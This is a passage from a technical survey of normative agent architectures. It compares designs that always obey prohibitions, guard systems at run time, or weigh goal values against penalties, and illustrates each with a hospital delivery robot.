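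A repair can also cause a new problem. Karpas and colleagues tried a law that required drivers to return each truck to the place where they had boarded it. This conflicted directly with some drivers' goals, which required the truck to end up somewhere else, so the researchers added an exception for drivers whose goals specified the truck's location. Every goal was then achievable again for a driver working alone, but one driver could now wait forever at a truck's original location after another had taken the truck to its destination. After changing a norm, designers should therefore repeat both the basic test and the check for interference.

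The remaining option is to change the goal. Oren and colleagues describe a student who wants to keep a library book for two weeks, until a project is due, but must return it within one. The student could settle for keeping it for one week. If library staff found this conflict while designing the system, they could extend the loan but not change what the student wants.

### When designers do not know the goals

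The basic test and all these repairs depend on knowing the goal. In an open system, the designer of the norms may never learn the goals of other people's agents. Tennenholtz (1998) adds that social laws assume obedient agents, and that agents with different designers may consider some laws irrational.

Focal states are a partial solution. The hospital could decide that a robot in any of 20 important rooms must be able to reach all the others, whatever its task. Checking this on an explicit map, ignoring interference between robots, takes only 20 searches, one from each room. But it protects only the goals the designer thought of. A norm may still make it impossible for a robot to inspect a storage cupboard, for example.

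Karpas and colleagues suggest that a designer who knows only the possible goals of each agent could let the planner choose among them when it looks for interference. This works because a single harmful combination shows that a law is not robust. To find blocked goals, however, the designer must test every possible goal, since a plan for one does not show that the others are achievable.

An agent usually knows its own goals, so once it learns the norms it can run the basic test or Pardo and Straßer's simulation. If it then finds a blocked goal, it may have no authority to change the norm. Designers can reduce this risk by imposing as few constraints as possible, as Fitoussi and Tennenholtz do, but the number of bans is only a rough guide to the risk, because banning corridor K alone stops every delivery to the ward, while banning both the ramp and the hospital garden stops none.

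## Agents that always obey and give up the goal

The simplest policy for an agent that meets a blocked goal at run time is to always obey the prohibition. The agent follows a compliant plan if it has one and otherwise gives up the goal. Implementations of this policy differ in how early the agent discovers the conflict and how many harmless plans it loses.

### Suppressing plans

Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck published an early design in 2009, in *Norm-Based Behaviour Modification in BDI Agents*. They used AgentSpeak(L), a BDI language, with an extension that lets an agent inspect and change its own plan library while it runs. An obligation gives the agent a new goal. A prohibition takes plans away:

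1. The agent receives a norm, along with the conditions that activate it and end it.
2. When a prohibition becomes active, the agent searches its library for plans that would break it. If the norm forbids an action, these are the plans that contain the action. If the norm forbids a state, they are the plans that would bring the state about.
3. The agent sets these plans aside so that it cannot choose them.
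4. When the prohibition expires, the agent puts them back.

Suppose the hospital robot's library contains one plan for the lift route and one for the ramp route. A ban on the lift suppresses the first plan, so the robot takes the ramp. A ban on corridor K suppresses both, so when the pharmacy asks for a delivery, the robot finds no plan and the goal fails. A ban on medicine in ward W has the same result. The agent therefore treats direct and indirect incompatibilities alike, and cannot tell either from a goal for which nobody wrote a plan. Restoring the plans later does not bring back the dropped goal, so the pharmacy has to ask again.

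The agent also cannot decide to break a norm, as Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues point out in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*.

Suppression can remove plans that would have complied. If the ban on medicine in the ward ends at minute 5, the robot can comply by waiting two minutes before it takes the lift. But if it suppresses both plans until the ban expires, it cannot set off before minute 5 and arrives at minute 8, too late for a deadline of minute 7. Suppression also removes compliant options when a plan is very general. If the library has a single plan for taking an item to any ward, suppressing it because of one ward stops deliveries to all of them. Meneguzzi and colleagues later complained that architectures of this kind limit an agent's autonomy more than the norms require. *Nu-BDI* (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2012) instead restricts particular instances of a plan, and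 also lets the agent violate a norm selectively.

Suppression can also come too late. BDI plans often contain subgoals, and the agent chooses a plan for each subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal. Suppose the delivery plan is to take the medicine out of the fridge and then achieve the subgoal of being at the ward. If the agent checks only the steps written in each plan, the ban on K suppresses the driving plans but not the delivery plan. The robot therefore takes the medicine out of the fridge before finding that it has no driving plan it can use to reach the ward.

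### Labelling options in NoA

Kollingbaum and Norman (2003), in *NoA*, presented an architecture in which obligations motivate an agent to act and prohibitions restrict what it does. NoA agents also choose from a plan library, but each plan lists its effects. Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, in *Norm Refinement*, use these lists to test whether a plan is consistent with the agent's norms. Let T_F be the set of forbidden actions, S_F the forbidden states and S_O the states the agent is obliged to achieve. A plan p is consistent if

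- p ∉ T_F,
- S_F ∩ effects(p) = ∅, and
- S_O ∩ neg_effects(p) = ∅,

where neg_effects(p) are the facts that p makes false. In words, the plan is not forbidden, brings about nothing forbidden and undoes nothing obligatory.

The agent then labels each obligation according to the plans that would fulfil it. The obligation is strongly consistent if all of those plans are consistent, weakly consistent if at least one is, and inconsistent if none is. If the robot's delivery is an obligation and each plan's effects include every place on its route, the labels are as follows.

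| Prohibition | Lift plan | Ramp plan | Label for the delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Consistent | Consistent | Strongly consistent |
| Never be at L | Inconsistent | Consistent | Weakly consistent |
| Never be at K | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| No medicine at W | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

The norms block the goal only in the "inconsistent" case, where every plan for the goal breaks a norm. A single compliant plan is enough to make the case "weakly consistent" instead. The difference between "strongly" and "weakly consistent" matters less. Adding a plan that breaks a norm turns a strongly consistent obligation into a weakly consistent one, but the agent can still follow every compliant plan it had before.

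The labels also depend on what the programmer counts as a plan. Hübner, Yan and colleagues observe in *Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts* that a plan in NoA is what they would call an action. If the robot's plans are single moves, the test covers only one move back from the goal, like the Conflict Checker. Neither move into the ward enters the corridor, so the delivery would count as strongly consistent under the ban on K even though the robot cannot complete it.

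A NoA agent takes into account whether a plan is labelled consistent or inconsistent, but it keeps inconsistent plans as options and may still choose to violate a norm. A designer who wants an agent that always obeys has to add a rule that it acts only on consistent plans.

But the labels can also help people who could change the norms see which changes would be enough. In an example from Kollingbaum and colleagues, a research institute has agreed to analyse a company's data, keep the data confidential and stay within a budget. It can use a free online service that requires users to publish their data, or a commercial one that costs more than the budget allows. The obligation to deliver the analysis is inconsistent, because each option breaks a different part of the contract, and an obedient agent would have to give up the analysis. If the company either lifts the confidentiality clause or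 raises the budget, one service becomes available and the obligation becomes weakly consistent.

In *Normative rational agents*, Tufiş and Ganascia extend the test to an agent's intentions. A plan passes only if it also preserves the effects of the plans the agent is already committed to. If a new prohibition passes both tests, the agent adopts a desire to avoid the forbidden state. If not, the agent compares the worst consequences of each course of action and may break the norm, so this part of the design no longer guarantees obedience.

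### Simulating the future before committing

Hübner and colleagues address the problem of agents discovering a conflict too late. They distinguish agents that check their next action, agents that check a plan before selecting it, and agents that check everything they would do for a goal before committing to it. The first kind needs little computation but may travel a long way before finding that it cannot continue. They found no earlier work on the third kind of agent and built one.

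Before accepting a goal, their agent runs a copy of itself in a simulated environment with a copy of the normative system. The simulated agent always takes the option it would normally prefer. If it reaches the goal without violating a norm, the real agent commits to the goal. If the simulation ends in a violation, the real agent searches the other options in its library for compliant sequences and chooses the one that departs least from its usual preferences. If there are none, it drops the goal.

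The researchers tested this on a grid where the shortest path crosses a restricted traffic zone. The agent's plans let it move in eight directions or stand still, and did not mention norms. In one version, the zone was forbidden from shortly after step 10 until step 1,000. The agent cut through part of the zone before the ban started and then went around the rest, which was faster than avoiding the zone entirely. When the ban applied only at the beginning, the agent stood still for six steps and then took the direct path. An agent that suppressed every plan involving the zone would have missed both solutions.

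Simulating the preferred course of action takes time proportional to its length, but searching for alternatives can take exponential time. The agent uses only the plans in its library and never invents one. Hübner and colleagues regard the library as a safety boundary because developers have checked its plans, and they accept that an agent may give up a goal that a new plan could have achieved. The agent's predictions also require that its model of the environment is complete and accurate, and that nobody else changes the environment. In a real city, another car could block the agent's way out of the zone just before the ban begins.

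### A guard outside the agent

In an open system, the operator cannot rely on agents to check themselves, but it can use a guard, a program that removes forbidden moves from the agents' options as the system runs. This turns the norm into a hard norm. In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) define a guard as a function that takes the system's history so far and returns the allowed next states. Because a guard uses this history, it can be less restrictive than a permanent deletion. For example, it could close the ward only to robots that have passed through an infectious area.

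A good guard prevents every violation, allows all compliant behaviour and never causes a deadlock, where it has removed every possible next state. Avoiding deadlock is harder than it looks.

Suppose the hospital bans the robot from both L and R but has a service tunnel, T, that leads from the pharmacy to the ward. The robot can wait in the pharmacy, but in the narrow corridor K it can neither stop nor turn around. A guard that looks one step ahead checks only whether the next place is forbidden. K is not forbidden, so the guard lets the robot enter. From K, the robot can go only to L or R, and the guard has to block both moves. The system is then in deadlock, and the robot can no longer reach the tunnel.

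A guard that looks two steps ahead prevents this. While the robot is still in the pharmacy, the guard removes the move into K because every way onward from K leads to a forbidden place. The robot takes the tunnel and delivers the medicine. A longer corridor would require a longer lookahead. In an example by Alechina and colleagues, a system can enter a branch where the violation comes three steps later. A guard with a lookahead of two lets the system enter and then deadlocks after one step, while a guard with a lookahead of three keeps the system out.

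For a norm that forbids certain states permanently, the lookahead never has to exceed the number of states in the system, which is six for this robot. But the operator can also do most of the work in advance:

1. Mark every forbidden state.
2. Mark every state from which all moves lead to marked states.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to mark.

For the robot, the calculation marks L and R, then K. The pharmacy stays unmarked because the robot can still take the tunnel. With this list, a guard needs to look only one step ahead. The calculation is fast when the operator has an explicit map, but checking whether a guard enforces a norm is PSPACE-hard in general.

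If the robot starts somewhere permitted and can always stand still, a one-step guard never causes a deadlock under a permanent ban. However, the robot may still fail to achieve its goal. It could enter K, find both exits closed and wait there forever with the medicine on board. It would break no norm, and the guard would have worked as intended, because the guard does not refer to the delivery.

The hospital could add the delivery to the norm by requiring that the robot eventually reach W. The most permissive guard for a norm φ is then

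G(h) = {s : some continuation of h through s satisfies φ},

where h is the history so far. This guard refuses K, since no continuation from there reaches the ward without a violation. But it cannot make the robot leave the pharmacy. At every minute, the robot could wait one more minute and still deliver later, so the guard allows it to wait, and may go on doing so forever. Alechina and colleagues prove that, in general, no guard can enforce such open-ended requirements while allowing everything that complies. The hospital can set a latest departure time, but this also rules out later deliveries that would have satisfied the original norm.

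Now suppose the hospital also closes the tunnel. The set G(h) is then empty before the robot moves, because the robot cannot reach the ward without entering a banned place. Alechina and colleagues show that when this set is empty, no guard can enforce the norm from that point without deadlock, so looking further ahead does not help. This is norm-goal incompatibility again, and the hospital has to give up either the delivery or one of the bans.

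### Plans that need proof of permission

A guard normally allows an action unless there is a reason to forbid it. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, reverse this default for sensitive actions. They add a precondition to a plan, so that the agent can carry it out only after proving that the person concerned considers it permissible. If the proof fails, the agent assumes the action is forbidden. For harmless actions such as walking, they suggest treating the action as permissible by default.

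The agent updates its conclusions as people add and change norms. As in the researchers' 2024 calculus, a later prohibition cancels an earlier permission that it fully covers. If a user, Karli, allows the agent to share her medical records but forbids it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, the narrower prohibition is an exception to the permission, whichever she stated first. When a permission and a prohibition only partly overlap, the prohibition applies in the overlap. A permission overrides an earlier prohibition only if it is at least as specific.

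Norms in this system only restrict the agent. "You must share my records with my children" permits the agent to share the records if another goal calls for it, but does not make it send them.

Olson and colleagues built the method into SocialBot, a dialogue agent that people can tell what they like and who may know it. If Jan asks what Karli likes, SocialBot looks up the answer and then tries to prove that Karli would allow Jan to hear it. It replies "I don't know" if it has no answer, and "Sorry I can't say" if it has one but cannot prove permission. In the second case, Jan's goal of finding out fails, but Jan learns that a norm is the reason, which an agent with an empty plan library could not have explained.

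SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, which covered every combination of norm conflicts and statements the researchers set out to test. In one, Plato likes juice and soda, forbids SocialBot to share his tastes in drinks with Socrates, and then permits it to share his taste in juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to answer, because the permission does not mention Socrates and the two norms only partly overlap. The result is good evidence that SocialBot applies its rules correctly, but weaker evidence of how it would handle ordinary conversation, because the researchers generated the dialogues themselves and tested only one kind of action, sharing preferences.

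The proof of permission is also weaker than it sounds, because the agent only has to find a permission and fail to find a prohibition that defeats it. If Karli allows the agent to share her records but says "Do not upset my husband," an agent that doesn't know which disclosures would upset him will find no conflict and share the records. Likewise, if the hospital robot has permission to deliver medicine and checks only the delivery, it will drive through the forbidden corridor. To prevent this, a designer has to make the check cover every step of the plan or tell the agent that delivering involves entering K.

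### When obedience costs too much

These designs are attractive mainly because they make the agent predictable. An operator can tell that the agent will stay out of the corridor without knowing how much it values its goal or how it estimates its chance of being caught. But this holds only for violations that the agent or guard can recognise in advance. Winikoff and colleagues note that standard BDI platforms cannot predict whether a course of action will bring about a forbidden condition. They suggest forbidding the action that leads to the condition instead, so that "do not be on the train without a ticket" becomes "do not board without a ticket". They admit that the two norms are not equivalent. A passenger whose ticket expires during the journey obeys the second norm but breaks the first.

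The drawback of this predictability is that the agent ignores how important the goal is. The robot gives up delivering an emergency drug as readily as a routine prescription, because neither a suppressed plan nor a guard includes any measure of the delivery's importance. Winikoff and colleagues argue that norms are useful partly because people can break them when the consequences of obeying become unacceptable. They mention people who went out during a COVID lockdown because they felt they needed to see their families.

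The hospital could keep its robot obedient and make exceptions itself, for instance by permitting one delivery despite the ban. That works if someone with the authority to do so hears about the problem in time. If the ban protects a sterile room that a single visit would contaminate, and a nurse can bring the medicine another way, the robot should obey and report that it could not deliver. But if the hospital has closed the corridor only to let a freshly cleaned floor dry, and a patient needs the drug within four minutes, an agent that always obeys will make the wrong choice unless somebody intervenes.

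## Agents that weigh the goal against the penalty

An agent that treats prohibitions as soft can drive across the drying floor when a patient urgently needs a drug, and stay out of the corridor when the delivery can wait. To do this, it needs a way to compare the value of the goal with the penalty for the violation. Some designs rank goals and sanctions in a single order of importance, while others assign both numerical values.

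### Ranking goals against sanctions

In N-2APL, a language that Alechina and colleagues designed for norm-aware agents, the programmer ranks how important it is for an agent to achieve each goal and to avoid each sanction. When an organisation sends the agent a prohibition, the message contains the forbidden condition p and the sanction s. The prohibition takes the priority of s and has no importance of its own, because Alechina and colleagues assume that agents want to avoid sanctions, not that they value compliance.

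The ranking is strict, so one higher-priority goal always matters more than any number of lower-priority goals. In their example, a reviewer may consider a late review for a major conference worse than a late review for a workshop, without having to decide whether it is as bad as two late workshop reviews.

A plan π violates a prohibition on p if

p ∈ effects(π),

where effects(π) contains the effects of every action in the plan that changes the environment. This includes steps along the way. Both of the hospital robot's routes include driving into corridor K, so both violate a ban on K, just as both violate a ban on medicine in ward W. In either case, the agent compares the priority of the delivery with that of the ban and drops the plan if the ban ranks higher.

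The agent also has to fit its plans into the time available. Alechina and colleagues call a plan atomic if the agent cannot carry it out at the same time as another atomic plan. Reviewing a paper is atomic because it needs the agent's full attention, although the agent can still eat a sandwich on a train while reviewing. For atomic plans that the agent has not yet started, the scheduling algorithm works as follows:

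1. Take the plan with the highest priority among those not yet considered.
2. Insert it into the schedule in order of deadline, which may delay plans with later deadlines.
3. Keep it if every plan in the schedule still meets its deadline and the new plan violates no prohibition of higher priority than its own.
4. Otherwise, drop it and restore the previous schedule. Then return to step 1.

Suppose the hospital robot has five jobs at minute 0, and the ban on K has priority 3. Each job is atomic, and each job's time includes driving to where it starts.

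| Job | Priority | Minutes needed | Deadline | Enters K? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency drug | 5 | 4 | 10 | Yes | Kept |
| Blood sample | 4 | 4 | 5 | No | Kept |
| Routine medicine | 3 | 4 | 12 | Yes | Kept |
| Clean linen | 2 | 1 | 20 | Yes | Dropped |
| Empty trolley | 1 | 4 | 15 | No | Dropped |

The algorithm first schedules the emergency drug, which outranks the ban. It then places the blood sample ahead of the drug, from minute 0 to 4, because the sample has an earlier deadline. The drug is more important, but it can move to minutes 4 to 8 and still arrive on time. The routine medicine fits from minute 8 to 12. The robot has time for the linen too, but the algorithm leaves it out because the ban outranks it. The trolley job violates no norm, but the robot could not finish it until minute 16, one minute too late.

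The routine medicine has the same priority as the ban, and the algorithm resolves ties in favour of the goal. A programmer who wants the robot to obey the ban must therefore give the ban a strictly higher priority. If the ban had priority 4, the robot would drop the routine medicine and have time to return the trolley. The formal standard that Alechina and colleagues set for their agents would allow the robot to drop this job even when the priorities are tied.

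The algorithm compares a plan only with the highest-ranking prohibition it violates, so a plan that violates ten prohibitions ranked below the goal passes as easily as a plan that violates one. The algorithm also does not look for a compliant alternative, so an N-2APL agent may break a norm that is compatible with its goal. For example, if a ban on the lift ranks below the delivery, the plan to use the lift passes even when the ramp would get the medicine there in time.

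### Why the agent settles for a good schedule

Ideally, the agent would choose the best set of plans, for example the one with the highest total value if the priorities are numbers. Alechina and colleagues show that finding this set is NP-complete. If all the plans have the same deadline, the agent faces the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable collection of items that fits into a bag. The plans are the items, and the time before the deadline is the size of the bag.

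They therefore use a weaker standard, which they call a preference-maximal set of plans. The agent may leave a plan out of the set for one of three reasons:

- it cannot carry out the plan in time even if it does nothing else;
- the plan does not fit together with plans in the set that have the same or higher priority;
- the plan violates a prohibition of the same or higher priority.

This definition specifies only when the agent may leave a plan out. It does not require the agent to leave out a plan that violates a higher-ranking prohibition, but the algorithm leaves out such plans anyway. The algorithm always finds a preference-maximal set, and its running time grows with the square of the number of plans.

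A preference-maximal set can be worse than the best set. Suppose the robot has ten minutes for three equally important jobs, where one takes ten minutes and the others take five each. If the algorithm considers the long job first, the robot does that job and drops the other two. The result is still preference-maximal, although the robot could have done two jobs instead of one.

The speed of the algorithm also depends on the assumption that prohibitions never expire. If a prohibition ends at a known time, the agent can comply by delaying the plan, so the plan has an earliest starting time as well as a deadline. Suppose K is closed until minute 3. The robot has a two-minute trip that starts in K, with a deadline of minute 5, and a four-minute job with a deadline of minute 12. If it starts the job immediately, it finishes at minute 4 and completes the trip at minute 6, which is too late. It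 should instead wait until minute 3, make the trip by minute 5 and finish the job by minute 9.

Working out when to wait becomes very hard when an agent has many jobs. Alechina and colleagues prove that if prohibitions have deadlines, no tractable procedure can guarantee even a preference-maximal set, assuming P ≠ NP. N-2APL therefore leaves out prohibitions with deadlines, which an agent could often satisfy just by waiting. The language also requires the agent to know in advance exactly how long each plan will take.

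### Adding up values and penalties

Shams and colleagues use numbers instead of ranks. Their 2017 model gives each goal g a value v(g) and each norm n a penalty c(n). The utility of a plan π is

Utility(π) = Σ v(g) − Σ c(n),

where the first sum covers the goals that the plan achieves and the second covers its violations. If a plan breaks the same norm twice, the penalty counts twice. The agent chooses a plan with the highest utility.

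In the earthquake scenario, the hospital is worth 25, the camp is worth 18, and each violation of the building ban subtracts 5. This formula gives the three plans scores of 25, 33 and 43. The best plan achieves both goals without a violation, so the agent does not have to choose between the camp and the norm.

The two violations in the plan that scores 33 don't help the agent. The program allows 13 time units. Detecting shocks takes until time 1, evacuating the area until 6 and securing it until 9. Building the shelter takes four units, so the agent has to start at 9. The ban from the first detection ended at 4, so the two violations must come from further detections at 7 and 8, which start new bans and which neither goal requires.

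If the best plan did not exist, the agent would choose this one over the hospital alone. The norm does not yet block the camp, but it would if the ban lasted ten time units instead of three. The ban would then run from time 1 to time 11, and the agent would still have to start building at 9, so every plan for the camp would break the norm. The best of them would score 25 + 18 − 5 = 38, compared with 25 for the hospital alone, so the agent would build the shelter and accept the penalty. If the penalty were 20 instead of 5, the camp plan would score only 23 and the agent would give up the camp.

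In general, if the camp requires k violations that cost c each, the agent pursues it when

kc < 18.

At a penalty of 5, the agent accepts three violations but not four. An N-2APL agent would instead accept any number of violations if it ranked the camp above the ban, and none if it ranked the ban above the camp.

The example also contains a mistake. In the formal model, the agent can evacuate the area only if it has detected shocks, and it can build a shelter only after the area is evacuated. But building also requires that no shocks have been detected, and no action in the model makes "shocks detected" false again. The agent can therefore never build the shelter, even if nobody forbids it, and the best possible score is 25. The program finds the plans that score 33 and 43 only because it omits the requirement that no shocks have been detected.

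This is a mistake in the example and does not affect the utility formula. The designers could correct it by adding an action that confirms the shocks have stopped. A search with no norms in force, the first step of the basic test, would have revealed the problem.

To be sure of finding the highest score, the program has to search every possible plan up to a maximum length, and users have to find that length by trial and error. Shams and colleagues describe the program as a proof of concept.

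### Counting violations in ν-BDI

ν-BDI, the architecture that Meneguzzi and colleagues presented in 2015, also scores plans, but it takes them from a plan library. The agent simulates each available option and calculates

utility = base utility + (f × w_f) − (v × w_v).

The base utility is the value of achieving the goal, f is the number of norms the option fulfils, and v is the number it violates. The weights w_f and w_v set how much each fulfilment adds and each violation subtracts.

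The algorithms that Meneguzzi and colleagues present calculate the utility of every option and select the option with the highest. In their introduction, they describe a technique for the "selective and incremental violation of norms" when an agent cannot otherwise achieve its goal, which suggests an agent that first looks for an option with no violations, then allows one violation, then two, and so on. The algorithms do not do this, but they mention that a designer could set a maximum number of violations. An agent could then admit violations one at a time by starting with a limit of zero and raising it by one whenever no option qualified.

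In their flood example, they score six options with a base utility of 0 and both weights set to 1. One norm prohibits evacuating people to area 2, which is unsafe, and the other requires sending emergency services from nearby.

| People go to | Emergency services come from | Prohibition | Obligation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
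| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent chooses the fourth option, which complies with both norms. If area 4 has no emergency services to send, the second and fourth options are removed, and three of the remaining options tie at 0. One evacuates people into an unsafe area, while the other two only bring the emergency services from too far away. Most people would consider the unsafe evacuation much worse, but the formula gives every violation the same weight. Raising the limit one violation at a time would not help the agent choose among the three, because each contains exactly one violation.

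The obvious solution is to give each norm its own penalty, as Shams and colleagues do. If the penalty were 10 for violating the prohibition and 1 for violating the obligation, the option that uses the unsafe area would score −9 and the other two would still score 0.

The reward for fulfilling norms can also raise a plan's score above that of an equally good plan that activates no prohibitions. In the flood plan, the agent's own first step activates the prohibition, and if the agent then obeys it until it expires, the score rises by one point. Setting w_f to zero removes this incentive to activate prohibitions and obey them.

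### When every plan costs too much

Scoring plans lets a penalty affect how an agent pursues a goal, but does not by itself allow the agent to give the goal up. Suppose the delivery has a base utility of 10, and entering K carries a penalty of 100. With w_f at zero, the lift route and the ramp route both score −90. The ν-BDI algorithm selects the option with the highest utility, even if that utility is negative, so the robot drives into the corridor. It would do so even if the penalty were a million.

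The model of Shams and colleagues has the same gap, because they count a sequence of actions as a plan only if it achieves at least one goal. In the earthquake scenario, the agent can pursue the hospital goal instead of the camp. But if the camp were its only goal and every plan for it incurred a penalty of 100, the best plan would score −82 and still be optimal by their definition.

Designers can solve this by adding the option of doing nothing, with a utility of 0. The agent then pursues a goal only if it is worth more than the penalties. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest something similar for the case where the base utility and w_f are both zero. Any violation then makes the score negative, so an agent that rejects negative scores never knowingly breaks a norm. With a positive base utility, the same rule would let the agent break a norm for a valuable enough goal.

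*Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, by Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues, describes an agent that clears bombs from a grid and has the option of doing nothing. It can move to a neighbouring square or stay where it is, and then pick up a bomb, blow one up or leave them all alone. It gains 10 for blowing up a bomb and 5 for picking one up. Moving onto a dangerous bomb violates a norm and carries a penalty of 1. Causing an explosion on its own square or a neighbouring one violates another norm and carries a penalty of 100.

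An agent that always obeys can never move if it is surrounded by dangerous bombs, because it cannot step onto a bomb and is too close to blow any of them up. An agent that weighs the penalties breaks the minor norm by stepping onto one of the bombs. The bomb on the opposite side is then two squares away, so the agent can blow it up without breaking the major norm. This scores 10 − 1 = 9 and opens a way out.

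In randomly generated worlds, this agent performed only slightly better than the obedient one. Oren and colleagues explain that the two behave differently only when bombs trap the agent, either in the open or against an edge or corner. Both agents were slow, taking about 13 seconds to choose each action, because they evaluated every possible way of carrying out the plan.

### The ticket and the fine

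Winikoff and colleagues show how programmers can implement this kind of choice in existing BDI languages without changing them. Their agent has to get to work and can walk, share a ride, drive or take public transport. Passengers on public transport must have a valid ticket or pay a fine.

The programmer turns the norm into a goal with three plans: buy a ticket, travel without one, or do nothing because the norm doesn't apply. The agent has to deal with this goal whenever it chooses public transport. Each plan has "valuings", which are properties such as its speed and cost, and the programmer states which valuings the agent prefers. These preferences don't have to be numbers or rank every pair of options, but they must not be circular. The agent may choose any option as long as it doesn't prefer another one.

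In the ticket example, a ticket costs 1, the anticipated fine is 1.5, driving costs 2 and sharing a ride costs 3. The anticipated fine depends on the size of the fine and how likely the agent thinks it is to get caught. The agent also multiplies the price of the ticket by a factor that represents its attitude to public spending. An agent that likes to support public services uses a factor below 1, so the ticket seems cheaper.

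If the agent values sustainability, it treats public transport as if it were as fast as driving and chooses by cost:

| Factor | Ticket seems to cost | Anticipated fine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Buy a ticket |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Travel without a ticket |
| 1, with driving cheaper than either | 1 | 1.5 | Drive |

In the last case, the norm changes the agent's plan without leading to a violation. An agent that didn't know about tickets would take public transport because it would seem free.

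For a prohibition on an action, Winikoff and colleagues replace the action in the agent's plans with a choice between carrying it out and leaving it out. This works well for their example, a ban on making phone calls on public transport, because an agent that leaves out a call can still get to work. It works less well for the ban on corridor K, because a robot that leaves out the step into the corridor cannot carry out the next step, and the delivery fails. Yet Winikoff and colleagues give the option of complying with a prohibition no valuing, because they say it has no effect. The robot would therefore ignore the loss of the delivery when comparing its options. To make the comparison fair, the programmer would have to attach that loss to the option of staying out of K.

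They also describe an agent that breaks a norm only after trying to comply. It would rather work from home, but a norm limits this to three days a week, so it sets off for the office. If the journey fails and the agent is going to be late for a meeting, it works from home, because being on time matters more to it than the limit. This resembles the incremental violation that Meneguzzi and colleagues describe, except that this agent discovers it cannot comply by trying and failing, rather than by simulating its options in advance.

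### When a penalty becomes a fee

The main objection to all these designs is that they turn a prohibition into a fee. The agent that travels without a ticket is choosing the cheaper of two fares. Winikoff and colleagues list loss of reputation as another consequence of breaking the norm, but the preferences in their example depend only on speed, sustainability and cost, so reputation does not affect the choice. Similarly, in the formula of Shams and colleagues, a ban on building with a penalty of 5 has the same effect as permission to build for a charge of 5.

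For some norms, a fee may be enough. Suppose the hospital closes K only because someone would have to mop the floor again, and mopping costs 5. If the penalty is also 5, the robot enters when the delivery is worth more than the mopping costs and otherwise stays out, which is what the hospital would want.

However, this works only if the penalty matches the harm. Suppose building a shelter too early after an earthquake does harm worth 30, but the penalty is still 5. The agent gains 18 − 5 = 13 from building, so it builds, even though the harm is greater than the value of the camp. The penalty must also account for undetected violations. If the agent expects to be caught one time in four, the penalty must be 120 for the expected penalty to be 30. In an open system, the operator may not know how likely other people's agents think they are to be caught, or how much they value their goals.

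Weighing a goal against a penalty can be wrong when the norm protects someone's rights, even if the penalty is set accurately. If Karli forbids an agent to tell her husband about her prescriptions, she isn't offering to sell the information. The agent still wrongs her if it tells him and pays a penalty, particularly if the money goes to someone else.

One response is to make the penalty very high. In the bomb-clearing example, the penalty for a nearby explosion is 100, ten times the reward for destroying a bomb, so the agent finds another way out. But a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. If a nearby explosion were the only way to reach ten more bombs, an agent that planned far enough ahead would gain 110 for destroying all eleven and lose 100 for the explosion.

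A designer who knows all the agent's goals can prevent this by setting the penalty higher than their total value. In the earthquake scenario, the two goals are worth a total of 43, so a penalty of 44 would give every plan that breaks the norm a score below zero. The agent must also have a compliant plan or the option of doing nothing, since otherwise it may choose a plan with a negative score. It must also expect to be caught. If it thinks the chance is one in a hundred, a penalty of 44 lowers a plan's expected score by only 0.44.

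A strict ranking avoids having to find the right number. If an N-2APL agent ranks the ban on K above deliveries, it will not enter the corridor for any number of them. But if it ranks one kind of delivery above the ban, it will enter as often as those deliveries require. Alechina and colleagues specify that an agent incurs a sanction every time it violates a prohibition, yet the ranking ignores how many sanctions accumulate. A fee would at least charge the agent as much for the tenth violation as for the first. The agent's programmer also sets the ranking, so an organisation can threaten a more severe sanction but cannot make the programmer rank it above the goal.

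A hard norm removes the choice of whether to comply. The hospital can lock a sterile room so that no robot can enter, however valuable its delivery. This gives up the flexibility that makes soft norms attractive, but the hospital could still use soft norms elsewhere, such as a penalty for crossing a wet floor.

Confidentiality is more difficult, because the hospital may not want robots to weigh a patient's confidentiality against a penalty, but it cannot always prevent a robot that needs the patient's records from disclosing them. It could program its own robots to rank confidentiality above every goal. If someone else programmed the robot, the hospital can either withhold the records, which rules out any task that depends on them, or rely on a penalty that the robot may choose to incur.

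## Deciding by motivation, agent type and argument

An agent that adds up values and penalties subtracts the same amount for a sanction whether or not it needs what the sanction takes away. But an hour out of service may keep one robot from doing its most important job and have no effect on another robot's work. In *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, López y López, Luck and d'Inverno (2005) therefore describe a sanction by the goals it would prevent the agent from achieving.

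### Comparing hindered goals

In this model, complying with a norm hinders a goal if the agent can't do both, and a punishment hinders a goal if the agent can't achieve it once punished. Let H_c be the set of the agent's goals that compliance would hinder, and H_p the set that the punishment would hinder. Under a strategy that López y López and colleagues call "pressured", the agent decides as follows:

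- If H_c is empty, it complies when H_p contains at least one goal, and otherwise ignores the norm.
- If H_c is not empty, it complies only when importance(H_p) > importance(H_c).

The importance function gives each set of goals a whole number that depends on the agent's motivations, meaning its desires and preferences. If the two sets are equally important, the agent breaks the norm. The agent still compares numbers, but nobody has to attach a fixed penalty to the norm.

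Suppose the hospital bans its robot from corridor K and impounds any robot that enters, holding it until the next morning. The robot may also have to collect a blood sample that afternoon, a goal with an importance of 6.

| Robot's jobs | Compliance hinders | Punishment hinders | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine medicine (4), blood sample (6) | 4 | 6 | Stay out |
| Emergency drug (9), blood sample (6) | 9 | 6 | Enter K |
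| Routine medicine (4) only | 4 | Nothing | Enter K |
| Blood sample (6) only | Nothing | 6 | Stay out |
| No jobs | Nothing | Nothing | Ignore the ban |

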